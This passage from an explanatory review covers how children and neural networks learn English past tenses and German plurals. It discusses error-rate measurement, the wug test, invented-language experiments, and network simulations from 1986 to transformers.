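The researchers knew that averages could mislead, since a child who made no errors for 28 months and then erred 96% of the time for one month would average only 3.3%. So they also calculated error rates for each month, which peaked at 6% for Adam, 12% for Sarah, 21% for Eve and 50% for Abe. They looked at each verb separately too, but set aside verbs with fewer than ten forms, because a verb that appears once can only have an error rate of 0% or 100%. In the invented record, the highest rate would be 10.4% when calculated by month and 40% when calculated by verb, and neither calculation would show that "throw" reached 80% in one month.

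Maratsos put the rare verbs back in, arguing that we learn little from one such verb but that an average over many is much more reliable. He left out verbs like "put", whose past and present look the same, and "be", which behaves unlike other verbs. Maslen and colleagues give his results for Adam as 3.6% overall, but 54% for the 22 verbs with fewer than ten forms.

Those verbs were rare on tape but may not have been rare in Adam's speech. The recordings averaged about 45 minutes a week, and Maratsos guessed that a child talks for about 40 hours a week. Adam would then have said about 50 forms for each one recorded, so he might have used a verb with six forms on tape about 300 times.

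Adam may have said "throwed" because he hadn't learned "threw" yet. To check, Maratsos looked only at what children said after their first correct use of a verb, and the error rates stayed high. He could follow 15 common verbs month by month in Abe's speech. Errors on eight of them, including "eat" and "go", declined slowly to zero. "Come", "hear" and "win" showed no clear decline, and Abe hardly ever got "say", "find" and "forget" wrong. Only "fall" improved sharply once the correct form appeared, which is what Maratsos would expect if a known form blocked the rule. Defenders of blocking could reply that children need hundreds of uses before they can reliably retrieve a form. Maratsos notes that their predictions would then be the same as those of an account in which "went" and "goed" compete until experience determines which one the child uses.

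Poor retrieval does not easily explain Abe's errors, because he learned words quickly and marked tense more consistently than Adam or Sarah. Marcus and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains part of the gap between his error rate and theirs. Where Abe said "comed", the other two may sometimes have said "come", which the measure does not count as an error. They estimate that counting these cases could raise the other children's rates by as much as ten percentage points, which would still leave Adam at about half of Abe's 23%. Maratsos points instead to the order of learning. Adam and Sarah had practised irregular forms for months before they used *-ed* much, while Abe learned both together, so his *-ed* competed more strongly with the irregular forms.

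Brian's denser record supports Maratsos on the main point. His overall error rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in one sample shortly before his third birthday. He used "came" correctly 18 times on tape before he first said "comed", and then kept making the error for almost a year. Ten of his eleven errors with "drive" were "droved", which is hard to explain as a failure to retrieve "drove". Marcus and colleagues suggest that in such cases the child retrieves the word but not the information that it is a past tense. That is possible, but it makes the retrieval account harder to refute.

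### What recordings leave open

Long periods of error count against a rule that stops as soon as the child knows the exception, but not against rules in general. Maratsos himself concludes that a rule could compete with a stored form just as well as two patterns in a network could compete with each other. As a child hears "threw" more often, retrieval should fail less often, and the connections that produce "threw" in an associative network should get stronger, so errors should decline gradually on either account.

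To separate the two, a researcher would want to give one child many more regular verbs while keeping the number of times the child hears "threw" the same. Nobody can do this with recordings. Vocabulary, practice and general grammar all grow with age, so a correlation between errors and any one of them may be due to another.

Recordings also miss most uses of rare verbs, which are the verbs children are most likely to keep getting wrong for a long time. If recordings capture one form in fifty, a verb that the child uses 100 times a year will appear in them about twice, and a month of constant errors on it would usually go unrecorded.

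Asking children directly produces more data but also changes the result. When Kuczaj asked children for the past tenses of real verbs, three- and four-year-olds overregularized 29% of the time and five- and six-year-olds 49%. Marcus and colleagues suspect that hearing the plain verb in the question makes errors like "goed" more likely. Abe's conversations offer some support for this, since an adult had just used the plain verb before 10.4% of his errors, compared with 4.4% of his correct uses of the same verbs.

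Researchers who train neural networks can avoid most of these problems. They can choose a set of exceptions in advance, save checkpoints often and test every exception at every checkpoint, without the tests affecting what the network learns. The results are most useful when reported item by item, as in the table above. Researchers should also record whether each wrong answer is the one the general pattern would give, since only those errors show the pattern overriding an exception.

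Suppose the household robot has learned to leave the half-finished jigsaw alone. As it gets better at tidying, it might start to pack the jigsaw away, then later relearn the exception. If the jigsaw is one of 200 objects in the test, this mistake lowers the score by only half a percentage point, and improvements elsewhere could easily hide it. Someone who chose a checkpoint by its average score might well pick one from when the robot was packing the jigsaw away.

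## Experiments with made-up words and invented languages

Recordings contain only the words a child happens to say, and researchers can't change what the child has already heard. Experimenters can get around the first problem by inventing words, and the second by inventing a whole language.

### Which endings children can add

Berko tested 61 first-graders, aged five and a half to seven, and 33 preschoolers aged four and five, 14 of whom answered only half the items. The children looked at pictures and finished sentences such as "There are two ___". Twelve college graduates did the same, and Berko used their answers as the standard for a correct response.

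| Word | Ending needed | Preschoolers correct | First-graders correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| wug | *z* sound | 76% | 97% |
| lun | *z* sound | 68% | 92% |
| tass | extra syllable | 28% | 39% |
| niz | extra syllable | 14% | 33% |
| glass (a real word) | extra syllable | 75% | 99% |
| rick | *t* sound | 73% | 73% |
| bing | *d* sound | 60% | 85% |
| bod | extra syllable | 14% | 31% |

Nearly all the first-graders could say "glasses", but most could not say "tasses". They had stored an example of the pattern but did not extend it to a word that differs by one or two sounds. Those who got "tass" wrong mostly left it unchanged, and 62% of all the children said "one tass, two tass", with great conviction. Berko concluded that the children had a simpler rule than adults do: add an *s* or *z* sound, unless the word already ends in a hissing sound and so already sounds plural. They also left verbs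 ending in *t* or *d* unchanged, as if "bod" were already a past tense.

The children seemed to apply this rule to whole classes of sounds. Few English words end in the *zh* sound of "kazh" and "garage", yet the children handled "kazh" much like "tass". The *f* of "heaf" sounds close to *s*, but only four of 89 children said "heafes". Neither how common an ending is nor how much it sounds like other endings explains both results.

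Other answers looked more like piecemeal learning. "Two nizzes", "the niz's hat" and "he nazzes" all need the same extra syllable after the same sound, but the children got them right 28%, 49% and 48% of the time. A child with one rule about sounds should do about equally well on all three. Berko suggested that children may have heard more verbs and possessives of this kind than plurals, which would mean they learn the ending separately for each use.

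Children and adults also differed on invented verbs that resemble irregular ones. Three-quarters of the adults turned "gling" into "glang" or "glung", while only one of 86 children said "glang". We would expect this if irregular answers come from stored irregular verbs, because most of the children didn't have those verbs yet. No preschooler could give "rang" as the past tense of "ring". When the experimenter accidentally said that the bell "rang" and asked one child what it had done, the child answered "ringed". After a correction, he insisted that this was what he had said.

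None of the adults left "mot" unchanged in the past tense, although about 19 English verbs, such as "cut", work that way. Only about ten verbs end in *-ing* like "gling", but nearly all of them are irregular, whereas many verbs ending in *t* are regular ("pat", "pit"). Berko took this to mean that people can extend the pattern of a small, consistent group of verbs to new verbs, even when they don't extend the pattern of a larger but inconsistent group.

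### Does similarity to regular verbs matter?

Prasada and Pinker tested whether similarity affects regular and irregular answers differently. They invented 60 verbs in six groups of ten. Three groups were less and less similar to families of irregular verbs, from "spling" through "ning" to "nist". The other three were less and less similar to regular verbs, from "plip", which rhymes with 18 of them, through "smaig", which rhymes with none, to "ploamph".

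In one experiment, 24 adults read definitions of the words and filled the gap in a sentence with a suitable form. They could add a second answer.

| Answers per ten verbs | Closest group | Middle group | Farthest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular answers, by distance from irregular verbs | 5.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| *-ed* answers, by distance from regular verbs | 9.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 |

The fall in irregular answers was statistically significant, but the fall in *-ed* answers was not. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since people used *-ed* on almost every verb in the second row, which left little room for variation. The count of irregular answers is somewhat inflated because it includes some spelling mistakes.

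Two further experiments, with 20 and 22 adults, used ratings, which leave more room for variation. Participants scored each verb and its possible past tenses from 1 to 7. The scores for *-ed* forms fell as the verbs got stranger, but "ploamphed" may sound bad simply because "ploamph" does, so Prasada and Pinker adjusted for the rating of the plain verb. After the adjustment, distance from regular verbs had no significant effect on the ratings of *-ed* forms, while distance from irregular verbs still lowered the ratings of forms like "splung".

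That favours a default rule, but a verb sounds natural partly because it resembles verbs we know, so adjusting for naturalness may also remove some of the effect of similarity. The firmer result is that even the strangest verbs got *-ed* about nine times out of ten.

### Regular endings that sound better than others

Albright and Hayes instead varied how reliably *-ed* applies to known verbs with a similar sound pattern. They chose their items with the rule learner described earlier, which combines "miss–missed" and "press–pressed" into "add *t* after a certain kind of vowel plus *s*". A third verb, "laugh–laughed", makes the rule much broader. Its last sound is *f*, so the learner keeps only the features that *f* and *s* share, roughly those of a hissing consonant made without the voice. Everything before that consonant becomes a blank, so the vowel no longer matters. After more verbs, such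 as "wish", the rule covers *f*, *s*, *sh* and the *th* of "bath".

The many English verbs with these endings are all regular, so the rule that applies to "blafe" has a very high score. "Gude" ends in *d*, like the irregular verbs "ride", "feed" and "hold", which count as misses for any broad rule about that ending. *Inductive Learning with Minimal Generalization*, a set of class notes on the method, uses the term "island of reliability" for a sound pattern where one change works unusually well.

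The researchers used 41 invented verbs of four kinds. According to the model, "blafe" should sound especially good as a regular verb, "spling" as an irregular one, "bize" as both and "gude" as neither. Some participants filled a gap in a short story about a friend who had once "rifed", and others rated the possible answers. The model's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.75 for regular forms and 0.57 for irregular forms. For the answers people produced themselves, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.33.

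A single default rule does not explain why "blafed" sounds better than "guded". A regular form may sound poor because an irregular one competes with it, as "splung" does with "splinged", but Albright and Hayes found that such competition could not explain the whole effect. It is also a weak explanation for "guded", because "gude" has no especially good irregular form.

A better defence is that people store some regular forms as well as building them. Prasada and Pinker had already allowed that stored forms might lend "mild analogical assistance" to similar new verbs. Booij, in *Lexical storage and regular processes*, likewise holds that speakers store some words that they could build by rule. This amendment keeps the default rule but makes the theory harder to test, because it can now explain most effects of sound on regular verbs. Its clearest remaining prediction is that *-ed* will never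 fail outright.

Pure analogy has trouble with the same data for a different reason. "Blafe" shares its last sound with "laugh", "cough" and "sniff", but little else. A learner that compares whole words will also give weight to verbs such as "blame", which share the beginning of "blafe" but not the final sound that matters. Albright and Hayes's analogical model could not pick out abstract patterns of this kind. Defenders of analogy have replied that other analogical models do better, so the result counts most against models that use overall similarity.

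These findings also change how we should read the earlier experiment. Narrow, very reliable rules cover "smeelth" and "smeenth" as well as "ploamph", all of which were among the ten strangest verbs Prasada and Pinker used. This may partly explain why the regular forms in that group held up.

One result counted against part of the model's design. A learner that hears "burn–burnt" may infer "add *t* after any consonant" and accept "prant" as the past tense of "pran". In the toy vocabulary of about 600 verbs, this rule applies to 511 and is right for 301. But a narrower rule, limited to consonants such as *p*, *b*, *s* and *z*, accounts for 300 of those 301. Of the 151 verbs the narrower rule doesn't cover, the broad rule is right for only one. Albright and Hayes therefore added a penalty for broad rules when a narrower rule accounts for nearly all their correct results. Yet participants gave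 forms like "prant" surprisingly high ratings, and the model matched them best with the penalty turned off. The researchers suspect that Americans know "burnt" mainly from books and find it prestigious. If so, the ratings partly measured the participants' ideas about good English.

The general approach has worked reasonably well on other languages. In *Were We There Already?*, Wilson and Li (2021) used rules learned in this way to predict average ratings of invented words in German, English and Dutch, and their results were competitive with those of other systems.

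### A default that few words take

In English, *-ed* is both the supposed default ending and the most common one, so a learner that gave unfamiliar verbs the most common ending would also say "ploamphed". To separate the two explanations, we need a language in which the default ending is rare.

Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues argued in *German inflection* (1995) that the German plural *-s* is such an ending. Only about 3% of the common nouns in Yang's count take it, but Germans use it for surnames, abbreviations and many borrowed words, where the usual noun patterns don't apply. The researchers also asked German speakers to rate plurals of invented nouns and concluded that *-s* acts as a default there too.

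If that is right, neither frequency nor similarity easily explains it. A learner that copied the most common pattern would choose *-en* or *-e*, and one that copied the most similar known noun would also seldom choose *-s*, because so few nouns take it. A rule that applies when nothing else does could produce *-s* however few nouns take it, so a rare default is much stronger evidence for a rule than a common default is.

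The argument depends on *-s* nouns having nothing in common except that other patterns don't fit them. But many are recognizably foreign or end in a full vowel, like "Auto". An invented noun that sounds strange in German may therefore resemble the known *-s* nouns. Speakers could also learn "names take *-s*" and "borrowings take *-s*" as separate local rules.

Later evidence also made *-s* look less special. In *Some problems with the lexical status of nondefault inflection*, Indefrey (1999) argued that speakers extend *-n* and *-e* to new nouns more freely than analogy would allow. When other researchers tested other German speakers on invented nouns like those of Marcus and colleagues, the answers varied widely, and *-s* was not the only ending that became more common on strange-sounding nouns.

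So German plurals are still evidence against the view that learners just follow the majority pattern. They give less support to the view that learners have strictly one rule and memorize everything else. Yang's account fits the evidence better. In it, several endings extend to new nouns within their own classes, and *-s* applies to the rest.

### Teaching a new language

Even with invented words, participants draw on years of experience with their own language. Schuler and colleagues avoided most of this by teaching people a small language with nine nouns. Every sentence began with "gentif", meaning "there is" or "there are". In one version, five nouns took the plural ending "ka" and four took other endings, such as "po" or "tay". In the other version, three nouns took "ka" and six took other endings. The Tolerance Principle allows 4.1 exceptions among nine items, so it predicts that learners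 will form a rule only in the first version.

Fifteen children, aged five to eight, and 20 adults repeated 72 sentences presented with pictures. They then gave the plural of each of six new nouns twice. The regular nouns were the most frequent in both versions, so learners always heard the ending "ka" most often.

| | Five regular, four exceptions | Three regular, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plural sentences with "ka" in training | 75% | 58.3% |
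| Children's use of "ka" on new nouns | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults' use of "ka" on new nouns | 65.0% | 51.7% |

The number of different nouns influenced children more than the number of repetitions. In the second version, they heard "ka" in most plural sentences but rarely used it with new nouns. Most often they left the new noun unchanged, much as Berko's children did with "tass".

Adults used "ka" about as often as they had heard it, which psychologists call probability matching. The study had only 20 adults, so it could easily have missed a small departure from matching. The researchers suggest that matching may be easy with only nine nouns to track, and that adults might act more like children if the vocabulary were larger.

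The children's results agree with the predicted threshold but don't locate it precisely, because the experiment tested four and six exceptions but not five, the smallest number that should block the rule. A simpler principle, "extend an ending if more than half of the nouns take it", predicts the same results as the threshold in both versions.

The earlier infant experiment, with 16 sentences, does separate these two principles. Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, tested 14-month-olds on a change of word order. Most of the sentences followed the pattern whether there were five exceptions or six, but the infants generalized only with five. Friedman and colleagues report that the infants did about as well with five exceptions as with none, which suggests a sudden drop rather than a gradual decline. Infants can't supply the missing form, though, so the experiment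 shows only that they told the patterns apart in new sentences, which demonstrates less than producing the right one would.

Children also treat exceptions differently from random variation. In other invented languages, where the same noun sometimes takes one form and sometimes another, children tend to use the more common form almost all the time. Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, connect this to deaf children whose parents learned American Sign Language late and use it inconsistently. The children's signing is more regular than their parents'. In the nine-noun language, by contrast, each noun always had the same ending, and children did not extend an ending that made up 58% of what they heard. Whether a learner forms a general rule may therefore depend on whether it can attach the irregular cases to particular words.

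### Choosing a test item and reading the answer

A test item is diagnostic only when the rival learners would answer it differently. Nobody has memorized the past tense of an invented word, but "rick" is so close to "kick" and "lick" that a rule and an analogy both produce "ricked". A better English item would sound as strange as "ploamph", end in a sound such as *d*, after which *-ed* is less reliable, and have no close irregular neighbour, since even people who firmly believe that *-ed* is the default expect such neighbours to interfere. Few invented words meet all these conditions. Researchers should check candidates against the whole vocabulary before the experiment, because an item that looks unlike anything in the language may still fall under a narrow rule that nobody had noticed.

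The task can also influence the answer. Adults in Berko's study preferred an irregular past tense for "gling", whereas adults in Prasada and Pinker's study produced at least as many irregular forms as *-ed* forms for only four of 60 verbs. People may look for a clever rhyme if they take the test as a word game, or choose *-ed* as the safer answer if they take it as a grammar quiz. In the nine-noun language, a child who says "ka" every time may have learned a rule for plurals or settled on one reply for the whole test. Adding singular nouns to the test would help distinguish these explanations, because a child who has learned the rule should leave "ka" off them.

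A graded average can also come from people who each behave in an all-or-nothing way. In the second version of the nine-noun language, where the average was 16.9%, one of the eight children used "ka" every time, so the other seven used it only about 5% of the time on average. In the first version, six of the seven children used it every time, and the remaining child must have used it on about two-fifths of the trials.

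The ratings of "blafed" and "guded" raise the same difficulty, because Albright and Hayes's correlations use averages for each verb. Suppose 80% of answers to "gude" are "guded". Every speaker might choose "guded" four times out of five, or four-fifths of speakers might always choose it and the rest never. Speakers have a graded preference only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, experimenters need to test each person several times on similar verbs and report individual results. The same precaution applies to networks trained from different seeds, since an average over runs can make two distinct solutions look like one intermediate solution.

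## Simulations: neural networks trained on inflection

Training a network gives researchers control that they lack with children, but it doesn't show what a child does. Still, if a network with no rule written into it makes the same errors as children, those errors alone can't prove that children have a rule.

### The 1986 network

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985) describes a network that takes in the sounds of a verb stem and produces the sounds of a past tense. The work appeared as a book chapter a year later.

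The network's units are either on or off and have no order. To represent the sequence of sounds in a word, Rumelhart and McClelland cut it into overlapping triples, counting the edge of the word as a sound. "Came" becomes edge-*k*-*a*, *k*-*a*-*m* and *a*-*m*-edge. One unit for every possible triple would have required over 42,000 units each for input and output, and about two billion connections, so they used triples of sound features instead. For example, one unit turns on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as in "came", "kid" and "map".

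The network had 460 such units for the stem and 460 for the past tense. Every stem unit connected directly to every past-tense unit. To decide whether a past-tense unit comes on, the network adds up the weights of its connections from the stem units that are on. If this sum is *s*, the unit comes on with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-\theta)/T}},$$

where *θ* is the unit's threshold and *T* sets how random the outcome is. Training then compares each unit with the correct past tense. If a unit stayed off but should have been on, training adds 1 to every weight that leads to it from an active stem unit and lowers its threshold by 1. If it came on wrongly, training does the reverse.

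A miniature version with eight input units and eight output units shows how one set of weights can hold both a general pattern and an exception. Each input switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The general pattern keeps the first two and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7, much as a regular verb keeps its stem and changes its ending. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular example, then on all 18 combinations. The table tracks output unit 7, which should be on when the input is 1-4-7. The percentages are calculated from the published weights, with a threshold of 0 and *T* at 15.

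| Training so far | Weight from input 1 | From input 4 | From input 7 | Sum | Chance that unit 7 comes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes, two examples | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 92% |
| then 10 passes, all 18 | 11 | 11 | −35 | −13 | 30% |
| 40 passes, all 18 | 20 | 22 | −50 | −8 | 37% |
| 500 passes, all 18 | 71 | 70 | −92 | 49 | 96% |

The last column falls and recovers, like a child's use of "went". With only two examples, nothing marks either one as the exception. Once all 18 are in training, the regular examples push down the weight from input 7, and the network starts to get the exception wrong. The weights from inputs 1 and 4 grow large only after the network has nearly mastered the regular examples. By the end, no single weight encodes the rule or the exception. The weights from inputs 1 and 4 together override the general pattern, but neither is large enough to do so alone. For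 the regular input 1-5-7, for example, the sum is −49, so unit 7 correctly stays off 96% of the time.

Rumelhart and McClelland used 506 real verbs for the full network. They first trained it with ten passes through the ten most frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, and then with 190 passes through a set of 420, 84 of them irregular. The network's performance on the frequent irregular verbs improved until the tenth pass and got worse on the eleventh, when the other 410 verbs were added. Until about the thirtieth pass, the two regularized forms of a verb ("gived" and "gaved", for example) were together stronger than the correct one, and then the correct forms slowly recovered.

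These strengths measure how well the network's output matched each of a few given candidates, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". A separate procedure did the scoring, because the network outputs a set of features, not a word. Rumelhart and McClelland estimated that letting the network choose among all strings of sounds throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time.

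The network also reproduced some details of children's errors that nobody had built in. In recordings of preschoolers' speech, Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin found that children regularized verbs like "blow" 80% of the time, but verbs like "feel" only 13% and verbs like "catch" only 10%. Just after the vocabulary grew, the network regularized the "blow" group most and the "feel" and "catch" groups least, though the differences were much smaller.

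Rumelhart and McClelland did allow a freer choice when they tested the trained network on the 86 rarest verbs, which they had kept out of training. For "cling" it produced both "clinged" and "clung", at similar strengths. Stranger answers included "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", and the network sometimes added the past-tense ending twice, as in "typted" and "stepted".

The model's score on the 72 regular verbs in this test depends on how we count. The correct form was the only answer above Rumelhart and McClelland's minimum strength for 48 verbs (67%), the strongest answer for 55 (76%), and one of the answers above the minimum for 60 (83%). For six verbs, including "jump" and "pump", the model produced no answer above the minimum.

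### Where the U-shape came from

*On Language and Connectionism* (Pinker and Prince, 1988) traced the network's U-shaped curve to its training schedule. Regular verbs made up 20% of the vocabulary for the first ten passes and 80% after that, and the network got worse at irregular verbs exactly when the proportion changed. Rumelhart and McClelland had argued that children's vocabularies also grow in a burst, and that the less common verbs in the burst are mostly regular. But Pinker and Prince found in records of four children that regular verbs stayed close to half of each child's verbs at every stage.

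Later counts for Sarah and Brian showed the share of regular verbs rising before the errors became common, but the rise was gradual. Plurals are another difficulty for the explanation. Nearly all English nouns are regular from the start, so a child can't meet a sudden increase in regular ones. Yet in the recordings, Adam said "feet" nine times before his first "foots", and Sarah said it 18 times before hers. These runs are short enough to be chance, which weakens the evidence from plurals.

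Pinker and Prince complained more broadly that this network could produce almost any learning curve, given a suitable order of verbs. We can infer little about the learner from a curve that results from the order of its training examples.

They also showed that a learner with explicit rules could make the same errors. In their sketch, each candidate rule gains strength with every verb that fits it. A rule's score is its strength multiplied by how closely it matches the verb, and the highest score wins. For "speak", the narrow rule behind "spoke" might have a strength of 1 and a match of 0.75, while the *-ed* rule has a strength of 2 and a match of 0.2, so "spoke" wins by 0.75 to 0.4. After two more regular verbs, the *-ed* rule's strength is 4 and its score is 0.8, so the learner switches to "speaked". The error comes from gradual strengthening and competition, which both a network and a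 set of rules can have, so a child's "speaked" is poor evidence for either.

Several of their other objections concerned how the network encodes sounds. "Slit" and "silt" share no triples, although they sound alike. The Australian language Oykangand distinguishes "albal" (straight) from "albalbal" (ramrod straight), but both words break down into the same set of triples, so the network can't tell them apart. And because it receives only the sounds of a stem, it can't learn both "ring–rang" and "wring–wrung".

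The most important objection for the question of rules is that nothing in the network represents "any stem". A default rule adds *-ed* whatever the stem sounds like, but the network has learned only what to do with particular combinations of features. It may therefore produce no clear output for a verb whose combinations were rare in training or were associated with conflicting endings. Pinker and Prince suggested that this was why it produced no output for "jump" and "pump". They expected many of these failures to persist in any network unless modellers copied ideas from rule-based theories.

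### Networks with a steadier vocabulary

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman responded to the complaint about the schedule with networks that had an extra layer of units between input and output. They trained them on invented verbs of a fixed length, keeping the vocabulary the same throughout training in 1991 and enlarging it gradually in 1993. The networks still made errors on irregular verbs they had previously got right, but there was no single dip. Each verb moved back and forth between its correct and regularized forms at its own pace. These errors therefore don't require a sudden increase in regular verbs. The pattern also looks more like Abe's record, in which some verbs stayed unstable for years while others were hardly ever wrong.

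Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to real English verbs with an encoder-decoder network, a type developed for machine translation. One part reads the stem one sound at a time, and the other writes the past tense one sound at a time, drawing on the stem as it goes. This preserves the order of the sounds, so the network can represent words like "albalbal". They gave the network no information about which sounds are alike.

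The dataset had 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular. The network trained on 80% of the verbs for 100 passes. Each verb appeared once per pass, and the vocabulary stayed the same throughout. The network learned nearly all the training verbs, including the irregular ones. On verbs outside the training set, it got 98.9% of the regular ones and 28.6% of the irregular ones right.

The second figure is less surprising than it sounds, because most of the five unseen irregular verbs that Kirov and Cotterell list as correct resembled verbs in the training set. "Retold", "partook" and "withdrew" were longer versions of training verbs, and "slung" resembled "flung" and "clung". "Forsook" was less obvious. When the network got an irregular verb wrong, it always regularized it, as in "throwed". Its few errors on regular verbs included "thun" for "thin" and "drooled" for "drawl", and it produced nothing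 like "membled".

The network's past-tense forms for individual verbs changed back and forth during training, as in Plunkett and Marchman's networks. The network first settled on "clinged", had changed to "clung" by the eleventh pass, returned to "clinged" on the fourteenth, and switched three more times before staying with "clung". Irregular verbs as a group showed no clear U-shape.

These results contradict Pinker and Prince's prediction about accuracy. They only partly answer the objection about "any stem", because the new verbs in this test were ordinary English words that resembled the training verbs. A stem that sounds nothing like English would be a harder test.

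### Different seeds, different second choices

Kirov and Cotterell also made a stronger claim, that their network treats invented verbs much as people do. They compared its answers with the answers Albright and Hayes had collected from adults. Their measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the network and the people put the verbs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, while Albright and Hayes's own rule learner scored 0.35 and 0.36.

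Those figures came from a single training run. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, repeated the training with ten seeds on each of two versions of the vocabulary. All 20 runs came close to the best possible accuracy on their training verbs. But their correlations with the human answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, so Kirov and Cotterell's run seems to have been a lucky one.

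The most probable past tense for each invented verb was mostly the same across runs, and it was usually the regular one. The second most probable varied. For "nold", for example, one run gave "nolded" a probability of 98.7% and "nelt" 1.2%, leaving 0.1% for everything else. Training rewards the network for one correct past tense per verb and doesn't favor any particular runner-up, so the runner-up can easily depend on the random seed.

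The household robot's training would leave a similar gap. Ten copies might all put a dirty mug in the dishwasher, but do different things with it when the dishwasher is full.

Corkery and colleagues then treated each run as one person in an experiment. They trained 50 networks, drew 100 answers per verb from each and pooled the answers. The correlation was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The pooled networks preferred an irregular past tense for four of the 58 invented verbs, whereas people did so for just one, "chind". Albright and Hayes's older rule learner did best on six of the eight measures of fit.

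The networks matched people best after only ten training passes, when the correlations were 0.47 and 0.50. But at that point they got just 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right, and any adult who can judge "nolded" does better than that on verbs like "went".

### A rare default and a new architecture

The German plural *-s* is a useful test for networks because it is rare but may act as a default. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting When There's No Majority*, trained the same type of encoder-decoder on German nouns and tested it on invented ones. German speakers used *-s* more for strange-sounding nouns than for familiar-sounding ones, and the network did the opposite. It also overused *-e*, the most common ending for real nouns of the same gender and length, and rarely produced *-en*, which speakers used often. We would expect these results from a learner that followed the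 local majority and had no default.

Dankers and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, used a simpler network that did produce *-s* more often for strange nouns, but the difference was not statistically significant. They attributed the network's frequent use of *-s* to the length of the words.

Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, tested five architectures on both languages, with ten seeds each. One was a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The other four were older encoder-decoders that read the stem in one direction or both, with or without attention. Attention lets the network draw on particular sounds in the stem as it produces the output. The table shows the networks' English results next to those of Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The last two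 columns give the rank correlation with people's ratings of invented past tenses.

| Learner | New regular verbs correct | Fit to ratings, regular forms | Fit to ratings, irregular forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.2% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Both directions, attention | 97.5% | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| One direction, attention | 96.5% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Both directions, no attention | 82.7% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
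| One direction, no attention | 77.7% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Rule learner | 99.7% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The transformer fits people best, slightly better than the rule learner. But the second most accurate network matches people's ratings of regular forms worst, behind two networks that are much less accurate. Across all architectures and types of ending in both languages, Wiemerslage and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and fit, so the network with the best score on new verbs isn't necessarily the one that generalizes most like a person.

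On German nouns, the transformer gave *-s* a higher average probability when the noun sounded strange, as people do. But when it had to give a single ending, it still chose *-e* too often.

### Many verbs or many repetitions

Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, used transformers to separate type frequency from token frequency. In one training set, irregular verbs appeared as often as they do in real text, while each regular verb appeared once per pass. Irregular verbs made up 92% of the training examples, yet the network inflected 95.7% of new regular verbs correctly. In another version, each pass contained 129 irregular verbs and a sample of only 48 regular ones, and accuracy on new regular verbs fell to 58.7%.

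Ma and Gao take this as a sign that the number of different regular verbs (their type frequency) matters more than their share of the repetitions, and that the networks have "some degree of symbolic learning". Both inferences are doubtful. By their settings, the first network was trained on regular verbs about 100,000 times and the second only 4,800 times, so the second may have had too little training. Sensitivity to type frequency also isn't unique to rule learners, since an analogical learner does better with more regular verbs to compare against.

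In another of their experiments, some networks had to output the label "regular" or "irregular" before the past tense. One of these networks got 10% of new irregular verbs right, and 54% when the researchers replaced its label with the correct one. It could therefore often produce the right irregular pattern, but had treated the verb as regular by default. Across all the networks they compared, about 90% of the errors on irregular verbs came from treating the verb as regular. This behavior looks like a default with exceptions, although nobody built one into the networks.

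Ma and Gao's networks were also more all-or-nothing than people. Of the two that best matched the human data, one gave only regular answers for 27 of the 58 invented verbs, and the other for 36. For all but one of the verbs, at least one human participant produced an irregular form. The correlation with people's answers for regular forms again varied widely, from −0.19 to 0.70, depending on the training set and settings.

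### From what works to what a learner uses

A successful simulation shows that a mechanism is sufficient for a behaviour. The 1986 network showed this for overregularization, which refuted the argument that only a rule could produce "goed". It could not show that children work the same way. Pinker and Prince's rule learner makes the same errors, which is a good reason to doubt that a successful simulation ever could. Failed simulations are equally limited as evidence. "Membled" came from one network with an awkward way of encoding sounds, and later networks don't make errors like it.

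Matching more of the data narrows the options only if the rival mechanisms predict different results. A network and a rule learner will both produce "blafed", so that answer doesn't distinguish them. Some models do make different predictions about how strongly people prefer "blafed" to "guded", or which form they rank second. But these measures also vary most from seed to seed, so we need many runs to find out what an architecture usually does, even though a single run can show what it is able to do.

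With large language models, researchers have reversed the method and now use simple learners as simulations to explain the network. In the work on *-ity* and *-ness* described earlier, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-J, a 2021 model, with one rule learner and one analogical learner. Besides the small advantage for analogy on adjectives in *-ous*, they found that GPT-J's preferences depended on how often individual words occurred in its training text, even for endings where English is regular. A store of remembered examples would produce this effect, but a rule that ignores individual words once it has formed would not.

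That is a better argument for analogy than the *-ous* adjectives, because it concerns cases where the two learners choose the same noun. But it compares GPT-J with only two programs, and a third, perhaps one that combines broad rules with stored words, might predict GPT-J's choices better than either. The most direct test would be to look inside the model for stored examples or a general operation, remove one of them, and see which behaviour fails.

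## Training experiments where a rule and a shortcut both fit the data

The networks in the last section mostly learned from real vocabularies, so whether a test word could separate two kinds of learner depended partly on luck. An experimenter who also writes the training data can ensure that the test separates them, by making the data fit two solutions equally well and testing only on cases where the two give different answers. Since the data favours neither solution, any consistent preference must come from the learner. Machine-learning researchers call such a preference an *inductive bias*.

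### Colour, shape and a green circle

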